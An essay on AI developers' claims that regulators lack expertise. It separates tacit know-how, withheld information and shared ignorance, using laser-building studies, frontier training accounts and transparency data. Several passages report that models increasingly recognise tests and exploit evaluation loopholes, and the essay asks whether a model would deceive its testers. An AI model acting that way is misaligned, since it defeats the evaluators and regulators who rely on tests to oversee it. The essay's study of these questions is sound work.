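# Know-how and withheld information in AI developers' claims to regulatory expertise

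## Three things a claim of expertise can mean

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta often argue that outsiders do not know enough to write good rules for their work. The argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which lawmakers usually define by the amount of computing power used to train them. Regulation of these models is new. The European Union regulates them through its AI Act, and California and New York through state laws. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries, found that most efforts to manage the risks remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into legal duties. By late 2026 the leading developers were asking for regulation themselves, in letters and policy papers,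 and the argument from expertise was mainly about who should write the rules, apply them and check compliance.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had also chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, put the argument bluntly on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023: "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible" (Fortune, 2023). Futurism also quoted him as saying that there was no one in the government "who could get it right". Instead of government rules, he wanted the main companies to agree among themselves not to race to the bottom.

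Neither sentence gives a reason. People outside the industry might fail to understand what is possible because they have never trained a model, because the companies have not shown them their results, or because nobody understands it, including Schmidt. A month earlier, Fortune (2023) reported, he had been more specific, saying he expected a clumsy response from government "because there are very few people in government who understand this stuff". A government can address that problem by hiring. Taken literally, the May remark means that officials could understand what is possible only by joining the industry. Schmidt's position later softened. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted him as accepting that "Government has a role" and that technologists should not decide alone.

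### One training run

The possible reasons are easier to tell apart in a single case. Training a frontier model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Thousands of specialised chips do this in parallel for weeks or months. At each step they run a batch of data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, called the loss, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. Engineers plot the loss during the run. It normally falls steeply at first and then slowly for a long time, but it can also jump, stall or creep upward because of a failing chip, a bad stretch of data, a poorly chosen setting or something nobody ever identifies. After this run, the developer trains the model further for particular tasks, tests it and releases it.

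Suppose an engineer looks at the loss curve in the seventh week of a training run and thinks the run is going wrong. The loss is still falling and no alarm has gone off, but she has watched a dozen runs and this one bothers her. She could list a few signs to look for, but a colleague could not make the same judgment from that list. She has know-how, which is skill that people gain by doing the work and cannot fully put into words.

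The developer also knows how many chip-hours the run has used, a chip-hour being one chip working for one hour. Understanding that figure takes no expertise, so a regulator lacks it only if the developer has not shared it. Withheld information consists of facts that a developer has on record, or could easily record, and does not share. The chip-hour count is a useful example because it is close to the quantity that laws use to decide which models to cover.

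Neither developers nor outsiders yet know whether the finished model would deceive its testers, so this is a case of shared ignorance. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A developer's guess may well be better than an outsider's, because the developer has closer access to its model and has run more tests on it, but it is still a guess. Rule-makers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": an early rule may entrench a measure that does not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

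The three meanings are easy to confuse because in each case the regulator lacks knowledge and the developer tells her so. The remedy is quite different for each, and an older literature on science and economics explains why.

### Building a laser from written instructions

Michael Polanyi gave the idea of know-how its modern form in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most of us can pick a familiar face out of a million but cannot say how we do it. Thornton (2013) notes in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that the slogan leaves the "cannot" unclear. It could mean that a person can put each piece of the knowledge into words but never all of it at once, or that the pieces themselves cannot be put into words. The difference matters to a regulator because patient questioning can make progress in the first case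 but not in the second.

The sociologist Harry Collins looked for such knowledge in physics laboratories. He studied the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory first operated in 1968. The device stayed classified for two years, and the laboratory announced it early in 1970. By then, nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half an atmosphere of pressure. The Canadians did it by sending a very short electrical pulse across the tube, so that an arc had no time to form. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

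In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He later did interviews at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several groups had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had hired someone from one. Four of the twelve main links through which the technique spread involved a person moving between laboratories for a long period. A single visit was often not enough, and builders went home, failed and called again. One group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave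 up.

The written instructions left out details that builders needed. In an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained that a builder working from the circuit diagram naturally stood the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance, which opposes rapid changes of current, was too high for the laser to fire. Builders who had been to a working laboratory put up a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Knowing that the wire mattered did not remove the difficulty. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) describes a physicist who knew that the leads had to be "short", made them short by his own standards, and failed. The instruction became a number, eight inches or less, only after researchers had worked out the electronics.

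The electrodes caused the opposite problem. The laboratory that supplied the design sent equations for their shape and left the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which one laboratory found impossible. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins reckoned that collaboration would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. The written account had omitted something essential about the wire and led readers to worry about something unimportant about the electrodes. A regulator who writes a rule from a developer's documents could likewise miss something essential or require something unimportant.

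The study is a limited guide to regulation. Collins allowed that a laboratory might conceivably build the laser from published sources, and he thought that scientists had written the early articles mainly to claim priority. A later article was far more complete, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but the American laboratory following it began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. More important, these people were trying to build a laser, and a regulator seldom needs to build anything. Judging may require only what Collins calls interactional expertise, a command of a field's language and judgement without the ability to do its work.

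Even judging requires a standard to judge by. Collins told Physics Today that a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so anyone could see whether a builder had succeeded. He found no equivalent for early detectors of gravitational waves. Physicists disagreed about whether a good detector should be detecting anything at all, and repeating the experiment settled nothing because they also disagreed about what counted as a proper repetition. Outsiders can similarly check whether an AI model writes working code, but a test for deception is closer to the gravitational-wave detector, since a model that passes may be honest or may have recognised the test.

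### Where skill shades into secrecy

In his 2010 book Collins divided tacit knowledge, his term for knowledge that people have not made explicit, by what keeps people from explaining it. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body and brain. A cyclist can balance without being able to state the rule she follows, and a formula would not help her, although a robot with faster reactions might use it. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. For example, people learn how close they may walk to a stranger in different circumstances by living among others who know, and no list of rules covers every case. Collins considers this the hardest kind to explain and expects it to remain so for the foreseeable future. Relational tacit knowledge, the weakest kind, is knowledge that one party could explain to another but has not because of their relationship.

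The engineer's unease about her loss curve probably draws on all of these. Some of it is trained perception, like recognising a face. Some is her team's shared sense of which oddities justify stopping an expensive run. The rest may be tips she would happily pass on if she realised the listener didn't know them.

Relational tacit knowledge includes secrets. Collins counts both what people deliberately conceal and what they leave unsaid because they misjudge what the listener already knows, or because neither party has noticed that it matters. Among the laser scientists he studied, nobody refused a visitor outright, but some showed only parts of the apparatus, and others answered whatever a visitor asked and volunteered nothing. The second tactic worked because the visitor did not know what to ask, and Collins got the scientists to admit to it only through detailed technical questioning. One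 said that he had "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins classed such secrets as tacit because nobody had written them down, they merged into other things that went untold for equally shallow reasons, and a rival could pick them up in the same way as a skill, by spending time close to the person who had them.

Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of the book, called relational tacit knowledge an interloper, because a fact that one person knows and does not tell another is explicit knowledge for the first and ignorance for the second, and tacit for neither. Collins had conceded part of this point in an earlier paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), which described concealed knowledge as not very interesting philosophically, because the obstacle is only a choice or a shortage of space in a journal. Taber's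 distinction is more useful for regulation, since a law can compel a company to hand over a fact but cannot compel a person to explain what she is unable to explain. Collins's observation still matters in practice, because an outsider who gets a polite, partial answer cannot easily tell whether the speaker is withholding something or is unable to explain more.

That uncertainty can benefit the speaker. The sociologist Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that people have used the unclear line between tacit and explicit knowledge strategically in labour conflicts and in professions' efforts to protect their autonomy. He recommends studying how people use the distinction in a dispute, rather than treating tacit knowledge as something a group simply has. An AI developer that tells legislators its work is too subtle for outside rules is using the distinction in this way,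 though it may also be right. Lynch's argument is a reason to ask for particulars, but it does not show that the skill is missing.

Know-how can also be hard to tell apart from ignorance. Some laser builders made their leads short by copying an existing design, without knowing that the length mattered. Thornton doubts that this counts as knowledge, tacit or otherwise, since the builders were not responding to the length of the lead at all. The originators understood the device little better. One scientist told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Similarly, a developer may carry a setting over from one successful run to the next without knowing what it does. Its engineers can then produce a model reliably and still be poor at explaining why it behaves as it does, which is often what a regulator wants to know.

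### Knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down

Much unwritten knowledge could be written down and is not secret. Collins describes an old warehouseman who can find any part in the store if someone shows him a broken one, though he could never list where everything is. The firm could replace him with numbered racks and a catalogue, but if he is reliable, it may sensibly decide that the catalogue is not worth its cost.

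The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray make a general argument from this kind of calculation in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000). To codify knowledge is to write it down so that a suitably trained reader can use it. In their view, much of what scholars call tacit is knowledge that people could codify but have not, because the benefit would not justify the money and time. They add that a group can seem to work by instinct when its members have absorbed a shared manual so thoroughly that nobody opens it any more. On this account, how much knowledge stays tacit depends on incentives. A developer that keeps no written account of why it stopped a run may have had no reason to write one, and a legal duty to do so would give it one. The duty would also take staff time, which is a fair objection, but a different one from the claim that the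 knowledge cannot be written down.

Others think economists and management scholars stretch this idea too far. In *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, Tsoukas rejects the popular view that tacit knowledge is knowledge that has not yet been made explicit. The laser study partly supports Tsoukas, since the word "short" meant little to a reader who had not seen how short.

How much of expert judgement can be put into words can partly be measured. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered 317 million human judgements on 2.8 million texts, including software maintainers' decisions to accept or refuse a proposed change. They trained one AI model on the texts and the verdicts, and another only on scores against criteria that a program or a written rubric could express. They then compared how well the two predicted people's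 choices. Written criteria captured at least 85 percent of the preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 percent in humour, creative writing and peer review. On individual software tasks, they missed between 8 and 28 percent. The researchers do not claim that the remainder is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's or Collins's sense, and accepting a software change is very different from steering a training run. Still, their figures count against the idea that most engineering judgement cannot be put into words.

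Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason why a central authority might never have the knowledge it needs. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he pointed to knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that a machine is standing idle or that a shipment could go by another route. Each piece is easy to state, but the pieces are scattered among many people, change daily, and lose their value when someone adds them up into statistics for a planner. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions, learning from prices what they need to know about the rest of the economy.

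A months-long training run is full of such circumstances, so Hayek's argument is a good one against a regulator who tried to direct the run from day to day. It is weaker against a general rule, such as requiring developers to test a model before release, because such a rule leaves the daily decisions to the developer. Hayek's argument also relies on prices to carry the relevant information. He accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that prices fail to do this when the damage falls on other people, as with factory smoke, and harm from a frontier model could fall largely on people who neither make nor buy it.

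### Two questions to ask of an objection

When a developer objects that outsiders lack the knowledge to write, apply or check a rule, two questions help identify the basis for the objection. Would it still hold if the regulator had all the developer's documents? Would it still hold if the regulator hired the developer's engineers?

Giving the regulator the documents would answer objections that depend on the chip-hour count, recorded test results or costs. It would not answer an objection that depends on reading a loss curve, because the regulator would have the plot but still not see in it what an engineer sees. Some cases fall in between. Collins's builders had internal reports but could not tell which details mattered, and a regulator with a million pages could be in the same position. It would then have the facts but lack a reader who knows the field.

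Hiring the engineers would bring over their know-how, together with the facts they remember and are legally free to repeat, but how quickly is uncertain. Collins's second long case concerned the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how long a crystal keeps ringing after it has been set vibrating. A Moscow group had reported very high values for about twenty years, and no Western laboratory could reproduce them. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, without success. After he came back for another week in June 1999 they got a high value, and a member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. The skill transferred slowly and through very few people. Collins found that the Glasgow team had come to trust the Russians after only a few days of working beside them, and that this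 trust outlasted months of failed measurements. Their trust proved justified, but a regulator staffed from the industry would acquire the engineers' confidence in their former employer along with their skill, and would have to judge whether that confidence was justified.

One or two recruits might also lack knowledge that their old team held only collectively. Still, if an objection disappears once the right people change employer, it was about staffing, as Schmidt's was in April 2023, and the way to address it is through pay and recruitment.

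Some objections would remain even if the regulator had the developer's documents and the help of its engineers. These rest on something neither side knows, or on something other than knowledge, such as the expense of complying or the fear of falling behind a competitor. For now, neither side knows whether a model would deceive its testers. A developer can fairly say that a regulator's rule on this may be wrong. But the developer's own rule could be wrong too, and skill at training models gives the developer no special standing to decide how much of that risk the public should bear.

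## The know-how that comes from training frontier models

The leading developers publish little about how their training runs go, so the best evidence of what the work involves comes from teams that describe their own runs in full. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) follows one run from the first plans to the finished product. The company, best known for hosting other people's models, trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 384 chips for nearly a month. The K2 Team, a group at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, went further in November 2026 by releasing six models with their training data, code, logs and saved intermediate versions. The largest has 375 billion parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026) explains the team's choices. Both teams work on a smaller scale than the leading developers, who may know things that neither team has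 had to learn.

### From the data to the launch

Before a training run, developers choose the text the model will learn from. They measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. SmolLM3 was trained on 11 trillion tokens and the largest K2-Horizon model on about 15 trillion. Obvious choices of text can be wrong. Hugging Face points out that adding a vast collection of scientific papers can make a small model worse, because the papers are specialised and narrow in style. Earlier research had recommended that a quarter of the text be computer code, but when the Hugging Face team tried this, scores on English tests fell. A tenth did no better on those tests than no code at all, but the team kept that share because it wanted a model that could program. In past projects, it had also tried two published methods for setting the proportions automatically, and neither beat careful trials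 by hand.

Developers run trials on small models or in short runs because a full run costs too much to repeat, but a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. The K2 Team compared three mixes of training text, one with more web text, one with more mathematics and one with more instructions and worked answers. In trial models with 1.5 billion parameters, the instruction-heavy mix did best, averaging 40.5 over 13 tests against 36.6 for the web-heavy mix. The team then trained 33 small models on each mix and fitted curves to how their errors fell as model size and the amount of text grew. It extended the curves to models about 20 times larger than any it had fitted, trained on about 340 times as much text, and used a second set of equations to convert the predicted errors into test scores. At 31 billion parameters the predicted order reversed, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mix and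 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one, and the K2 Team chose the web-heavy mix.

The method, the scores and the proportions are all published, so another team can copy the procedure. The team used its judgement in trusting a prediction over a measurement. It never checked that judgement directly, because its production models all used versions of the web-heavy mix. The team also halved the batch size, the amount of text the model reads before each adjustment, on thinner evidence. In three trial models, halving the batch lowered the error on the training text by 2.7 to 5.1 percent. On text the models had not seen, the error fell by 1.1 percent for one model and 0.4 percent for another, and rose slightly for the third.

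Some problems appear only when the full run starts. Within hours of Hugging Face launching the full training run for SmolLM3, training speed collapsed. The shared storage system was discarding parts of the 24-terabyte dataset and fetching them back. The engineers copied the data onto each machine's own disks, but the drops continued. They suspected the hardware until they reproduced the fault on one machine after another. The cause was the program that feeds text to the chips. It built an index that grew with the number of steps in the run, and the trial runs had been too short to reveal the problem. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of training on a cluster of 504 chips, also describes a storage bottleneck that appeared only at full operating scale.

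After Hugging Face replaced the program, the loss curve looked noisier. The team remembered a bug from a few years earlier, when its code had shuffled whole documents but not the passages within each batch, and found a similar fault in the new program. This is the clearest case of know-how in the playbook, because no written procedure led from a slightly rough curve to a shuffling error. The team later found another bug, in how it split the model's calculations between chips, and restarted the run after a trillion tokens. Hugging Face calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and advises teams to train a new model every two or three months, because those that train more often improve faster.

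### Failures during the run

Hardware failures show how quickly this kind of experience can become written procedure. In 2024 Meta reported on the training of Llama 3, which ran for 54 days on 16,384 chips. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and hardware caused 78 percent of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which repeats Meta's figures. Automatic recovery still kept the run productive more than 90 percent of the time.

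A later and fuller account from Meta, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), classified the causes of 678 interruptions in training on about 32,000 chips. Faulty chip calculations had been the most common cause, but fell to fourth after engineers fixed particular faults and learned to isolate misbehaving chips quickly. Software now detects and removes most failing machines without help, but it did much worse with machines that produced wrong numbers and reported no fault. These numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven machines. Finding the root cause took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

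The engineers then wrote a tool that runs identical training steps on separate machines and compares the results to find any machine that gives a different answer. The tool automated part of the work that had depended on a few patient investigators. The same team also reduced the time that large clusters lose to failures. With 100,000 chips, a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of 10 minutes would have left the cluster productive only 44 percent of the time. Salpekar and colleagues raised this to 80 percent by dividing the chips into groups that can continue while one group recovers. A competitor that reads the paper still has to build the system, but it knows which design worked and how much it helped.

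Handling sudden jumps in the loss is harder to automate. *K2-Horizon* describes a program that checks the recent loss every 30 minutes and restarts the run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, if the loss exceeds 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and 1.2 for at least one of them. These thresholds suit only this run, and someone has to choose new ones if the usual range of the loss shifts, for example because the data change. The program can also restart from the same checkpoint repeatedly. The team left this flaw in on purpose, because engineers can take repeated failure at one place as a signal to step in and decide how far back to go.

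Near step 199,555 of the largest model's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 and kept failing at almost the same place. Going back to step 196,000 got it past that point, but new spikes appeared later. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times and moved on only after going back to step 200,000. Over all of the model's pre-training, the main stage in which it learns to predict text, the run went back beyond the latest checkpoint 40 times, once by 4,217 steps. Anyone can now study these decisions, but choosing how far to go back took judgement and trial and error.

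It is unclear how well anyone can predict trouble in a training run. The K2 Team found that the gradient norm, a measure of how large an adjustment each step calls for, gave warning of a spike only in the last ten steps, when the spike may already have begun. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge training runs as a researcher does, from the settings and the early part of the curve. One test included 100 runs that eventually failed and 200 healthy ones. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, the best general monitor caught 41 percent of the failures. The only monitor that did better read the same signal the researchers had used to label many of the failures. The study compared only computer programs, so an experienced engineer might do better than all of them. But it did not measure the instinct for a failing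 run that a developer might claim its engineers have, and its logs gave little support for such an ability.

### Reinforcement learning and evaluation

After pre-training, developers train the model on tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The K2 Team made five copies of its largest model and trained one each for search, office work, using software tools, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when it should. It then combined the copies' parameters into one model, tested it, and repaired the gaps with a final round of training on examples.

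The recipe needed changes to work on the other models. On the smallest one, the mathematics training made the outputs lose their variety, so the team alternated mathematics with coding. The team's other small models tended to fall into repetitive loops after long tasks and needed a further stage of training. Hugging Face warns that the standard reinforcement-learning algorithms are notoriously hard to program correctly, and that a small error in scaling the numbers can waste days of computing.

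Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this stage is also the hardest to learn from records. They collected 682 real training runs, showed forecasters the first fifth of each, and scored their predictions for the rest. Repeating the last observed value earned 0 and a perfect forecast earned 1. On loss curves, the best AI model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program, which had no information about the experiment, scored 0.62. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, the AI model scored 0.43 and the curve-fitting program 0.13. When the researchers trained a small model on public logs, it matched the best large model on loss curves, but training on more logs made its reward-curve forecasts worse. They note that people also write up rewards and failures least often.

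Evaluating a model requires knowing when a score is misleading, even though evaluation looks like the most codified stage, with public tests and numerical scores. During the training of one of the smaller K2-Horizon models, scores at a single checkpoint fell by about 28 points on a test of knowledge and reasoning and about 15 on a mathematics test. The loss looked normal, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint. Test questions can also leak into the training data and inflate scores. The K2 Team removed 88,625 documents that overlapped with its tests, but its scan cannot detect paraphrased or translated questions.

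Hugging Face tested its model partly by chatting with intermediate versions, which it calls vibe testing. It discovered that its own code had deleted every system message (the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave) from the training examples, and that a dataset that looked excellent on paper had taught the model to answer "How are you?" with equations. Neither fault had shown up in the test scores. Anyone who used the model could have noticed the equations, so the episode is as much evidence for the value of patience and access as for that of rare skill.

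### How much stays unwritten

The problem Collins found among laser builders can be measured in machine learning, because a reader can try to rebuild the software a paper describes and compare results. Research papers leave out many of the choices their authors made, such as how to prepare the data or how long to train. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, define tacit knowledge as the decisions an AI agent cannot work out from the paper alone but can work out with further resources. They give each of Collins's categories an operational meaning. Relational knowledge is what the agent can recover from the papers the target paper cites and from their code. Somatic knowledge requires running the program and observing the results. Collective knowledge emerges only from comparing many implementations across a research community.

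The researchers built an agent called PaperRepro with a separate procedure for each category. They used 191 papers for training, 30 for validation and 40 for the final test, covering ten tasks in recommendation systems, time-series analysis and graph learning. The test papers all appeared after the start of 2025, to reduce the chance that the underlying AI model had been trained on them. The researchers measured the gap between the rebuilt program's results and the original's as a percentage of the larger of the two. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04 percent, compared with about 34.7 percent for the best earlier system running on the same AI model. PaperRepro came within 10 percent on seven of the ten tasks and did worst on detecting anomalies in time series, where the gap was about 25 percent.

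Li and colleagues then removed the procedures one at a time. Without the step where the agent ran and corrected its program, the gap rose to about 50 percent in the two fields they tested. Without the lessons from many implementations it rose to between 37 and 39 percent, and without the detailed comparison with cited work to between 22 and 25 percent. Practice therefore supplied more of what the papers omitted than further reading did, which agrees with Hugging Face's view of training. But an AI agent did the practising, and it wrote down the lessons from many implementations as rules that also helped other AI models.

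The definition counts a decision as tacit only if the agent eventually recovers it, so the experiment cannot measure knowledge that the agent could never recover. The remaining 10 percent is not an estimate of such knowledge, since a rebuilt program can differ from the original for many reasons. The experiment also used small research programs that an agent could run and correct repeatedly, whereas nobody can run a frontier training programme forty times to find out what a paper left out.

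Much of the missing detail about large models is information that developers could write down. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents for 41 model releases against 24 items about pre-training, such as the data sources and the methods used to process them. The average release met 8.9 of the items. The average was 5.2 where the developer published the model's parameters but little else, and 16.1 where it also published substantial training code and information about the data. This gap is partly a result of the method, because the availability of code and data determined both the grouping and some of the scores. Still, the fully open group shows that these details can be documented, so where they are missing, developers have mostly withheld them.

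Even an engineer's experience of past runs is partly recorded. Zhao and colleagues gave an AI model the complete curves of three related runs before it made a forecast, which cut its error on loss curves by 39 percent. Giving models a programming environment and a literature search helped much less. The researchers also trained 72 small models, some with a code change that took effect only after the part of the curve shown to the forecaster. When given a plain description of the change, the two strongest AI models correctly predicted which run would end better in all 36 pairs. A developer that kept its logs could therefore give an outsider much of the material from which its engineers learned.

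Language models may also help with what experts cannot explain. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) studied short exchanges in which a child makes a mistake in mathematics and a tutor replies. Other researchers had already interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step guide. Cho's team asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the experts' way of thinking from 320 exchanges, each with a novice's reply and an expert's. They then gave the interview-based guide, GPT-4o's guide or no guide to groups of about 90 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics.

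On a ten-point scale, novices with no guide scored 0.84 below the experts. The gap was 0.43 with the guide the experts wrote, and it disappeared with the guide that GPT-4o drew from the exchanges. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any exchanges did no better than the experts' guide. The replies improved mostly in how caring they were, with no clear gain in usefulness, and GPT-4o did the scoring. The result weakens the assumption that when experts cannot explain a judgement, nobody else can explain it for them, although steering a training run is very different from correcting a child's arithmetic. The method needs records of what the experts did, such as *K2-Horizon*'s history of restarts.

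### What competitors' behaviour suggests

The sums developers offer to recruit researchers are some evidence that much of the skill is personal and can't be learned from published papers. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer disputed this, saying that only a few people in senior posts could expect anything like it. That summer, the New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years.

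Pay is still a crude measure of know-how. An employer may be paying for a researcher's ideas for the next model, her knowledge of a rival's plans, or her absence from the rival's staff. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, which was among the most capable open models when Meta released it the year before. If so, high pay reflects how few people have led the largest training runs more than how long others would need to learn to do so.

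Two lawsuits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, concern the other kind of knowledge. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to get source code and methods for building data centres quickly. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI, with permission to amend it, because it described what departing employees had done but did not show misconduct by OpenAI itself.

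Courts in such cases have to draw almost the same line as that between know-how and withheld information. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An employer can stop a former employee from using its trade secrets, but it cannot claim her general skill, knowledge and experience, even if she acquired them at its expense. Under a similar rule in English law, the Court of Appeal in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986) allowed a former sales manager to use what he knew of his old employer's customers, routes and prices in a rival business selling chickens from vans. In California, where many AI developers have their headquarters, the law generally voids contracts that forbid people to join a competitor. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 does not let a court restrict someone's new job merely because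 of what she knows.

The match is not exact. American courts have protected customer lists that an employee took only in her memory, and knowledge of a costly failed experiment can be a trade secret because it saves a rival from repeating the failure. Much of a training engineer's skill is remembering what did not work, so a court could treat some of it as either general skill or a trade secret.

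Even so, the rule makes it harder for a developer to argue from expertise. If its knowledge is general skill, its engineers may lawfully take it to a rival, a university or a government. If the knowledge is a trade secret, the developer would have to describe it to a judge to protect it, and could describe it to a regulator under a duty of confidence. The developer may have both kinds, but it cannot easily claim that the same piece of knowledge is both too subtle to describe and company property.

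The knowledge spreads quickly in any case. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and a paper explaining how it had trained the model with reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. It later estimated that Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones. In November 2026 the largest K2-Horizon model scored higher than one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and close to another on a test of using software tools, though it was weaker on expert-level science.

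These lags reflect more than know-how, because followers also need chips and developers may keep stronger models unreleased. Some followers learn from the leaders' products without learning how the leaders made them. For example, the K2 Team used two newer models from other companies, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to write tasks and example solutions for its own training. The lags suggest that the leaders' private skill gives them a lead of months rather than decades. This is less reassuring to regulators than to competitors, because the followers are skilled teams that train models themselves.

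### Which rules need the skill

None of this implies that writing safety rules takes the same skill as training a model. A rule contains many separate decisions, which call for different kinds of knowledge.

| Decision | Does it need training know-how? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| When in a run to require safety tests | Yes | Whether a saved version is representative, and what a pause would cost |
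| The threshold that triggers a duty | Yes | Which computing to count, and whether the figure will keep its meaning |
| Which failures developers must report | In part | Telling routine faults from unusual ones, and deciding which harms matter |
| How soon they must report | Very little | How fast the authorities need to act, and how long staff need to write a notice |
| Penalties and protection for whistleblowers | No | Law, and what deters companies |
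| How much risk is acceptable | No | The values of the people who would bear it |

Engineers could help most with the timing of tests. A half-trained model can be tested without stopping the run, which an official might not know. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and usually kept one every 5,000 steps for evaluation, so another group of chips could test those copies while training went on. An engineer would probably also suggest testing several checkpoints where an official might choose only one, because the temporary 28-point drop shows that a single test could be misleading.

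Drafters who set a threshold in computing power must also say whether to count discarded stretches of training, the dozens of small trial models, and the copies that were trained separately and merged. A definition that leaves these out gives a developer room to stay under the threshold, and one that includes everything may be hard to apply. A threshold can also go out of date, as the K2 Team's loss limits would if its data changed. Someone who has never seen a training run could easily miss these problems, but a careful drafter can understand them once they are explained, and the explanation need not come from the company that the law will cover.

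Reporting rules require know-how from training frontier models only for some details. On a cluster where hardware fails every few minutes or hours, a duty to report every training failure would bury a regulator in notices about broken memory chips, and an engineer could help write an exclusion for them. Setting deadlines mostly does not require this know-how. A developer can report that something dangerous has happened without understanding the fault, so a 24-hour limit for a first notice depends on what the authorities could do with the news. A 24-hour limit for explaining the cause would be a mistake, because the engineers in Salpekar and colleagues' account sometimes needed days to trace a numerical error. Know-how improves the rule here by showing that the explanation needs a separate, later deadline.

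Training skill does not settle how much risk is acceptable, as the case of a model that might deceive its testers has already shown.

Developers have a better argument when regulators first decide what to write rules about. The people who train the newest models are often the first to see a new kind of failure, and a drafter cannot ask about a problem she has never heard of. A developer might reasonably conclude that it should be consulted early. But while noticing a failure may take skill, describing it afterwards usually takes much less. Hugging Face, for example, needed experience to find its shuffling bug but then explained it in a few sentences.

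## What developers keep back

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model, with a technical report of nearly 100 pages that gave test scores at length but no details of the model's size, hardware, computing power or training data. OpenAI said it withheld them because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". For GPT-3, less than three years earlier, it had published most of these details, including the 175 billion parameters, the roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations used in training, and the share of the text that came from each of five collections. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the stronger reason at the time, but that he expected safety to become more important.

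OpenAI published figures for GPT-3 that it withheld for GPT-4. The change had nothing to do with know-how, since OpenAI had the GPT-4 figures on file and a reader who could follow the earlier numbers could have followed the later ones. In October 2023, Stanford researchers launched an index of how much AI companies publish. Rishi Bommasani, one of its designers, cited OpenAI as his example of how the industry was becoming less open, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023).

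The withheld information most useful to rule-writers is how much computing power went into a model, what data went into it, which failures the developer has recorded, and what its safety measures cost.

### How much is public

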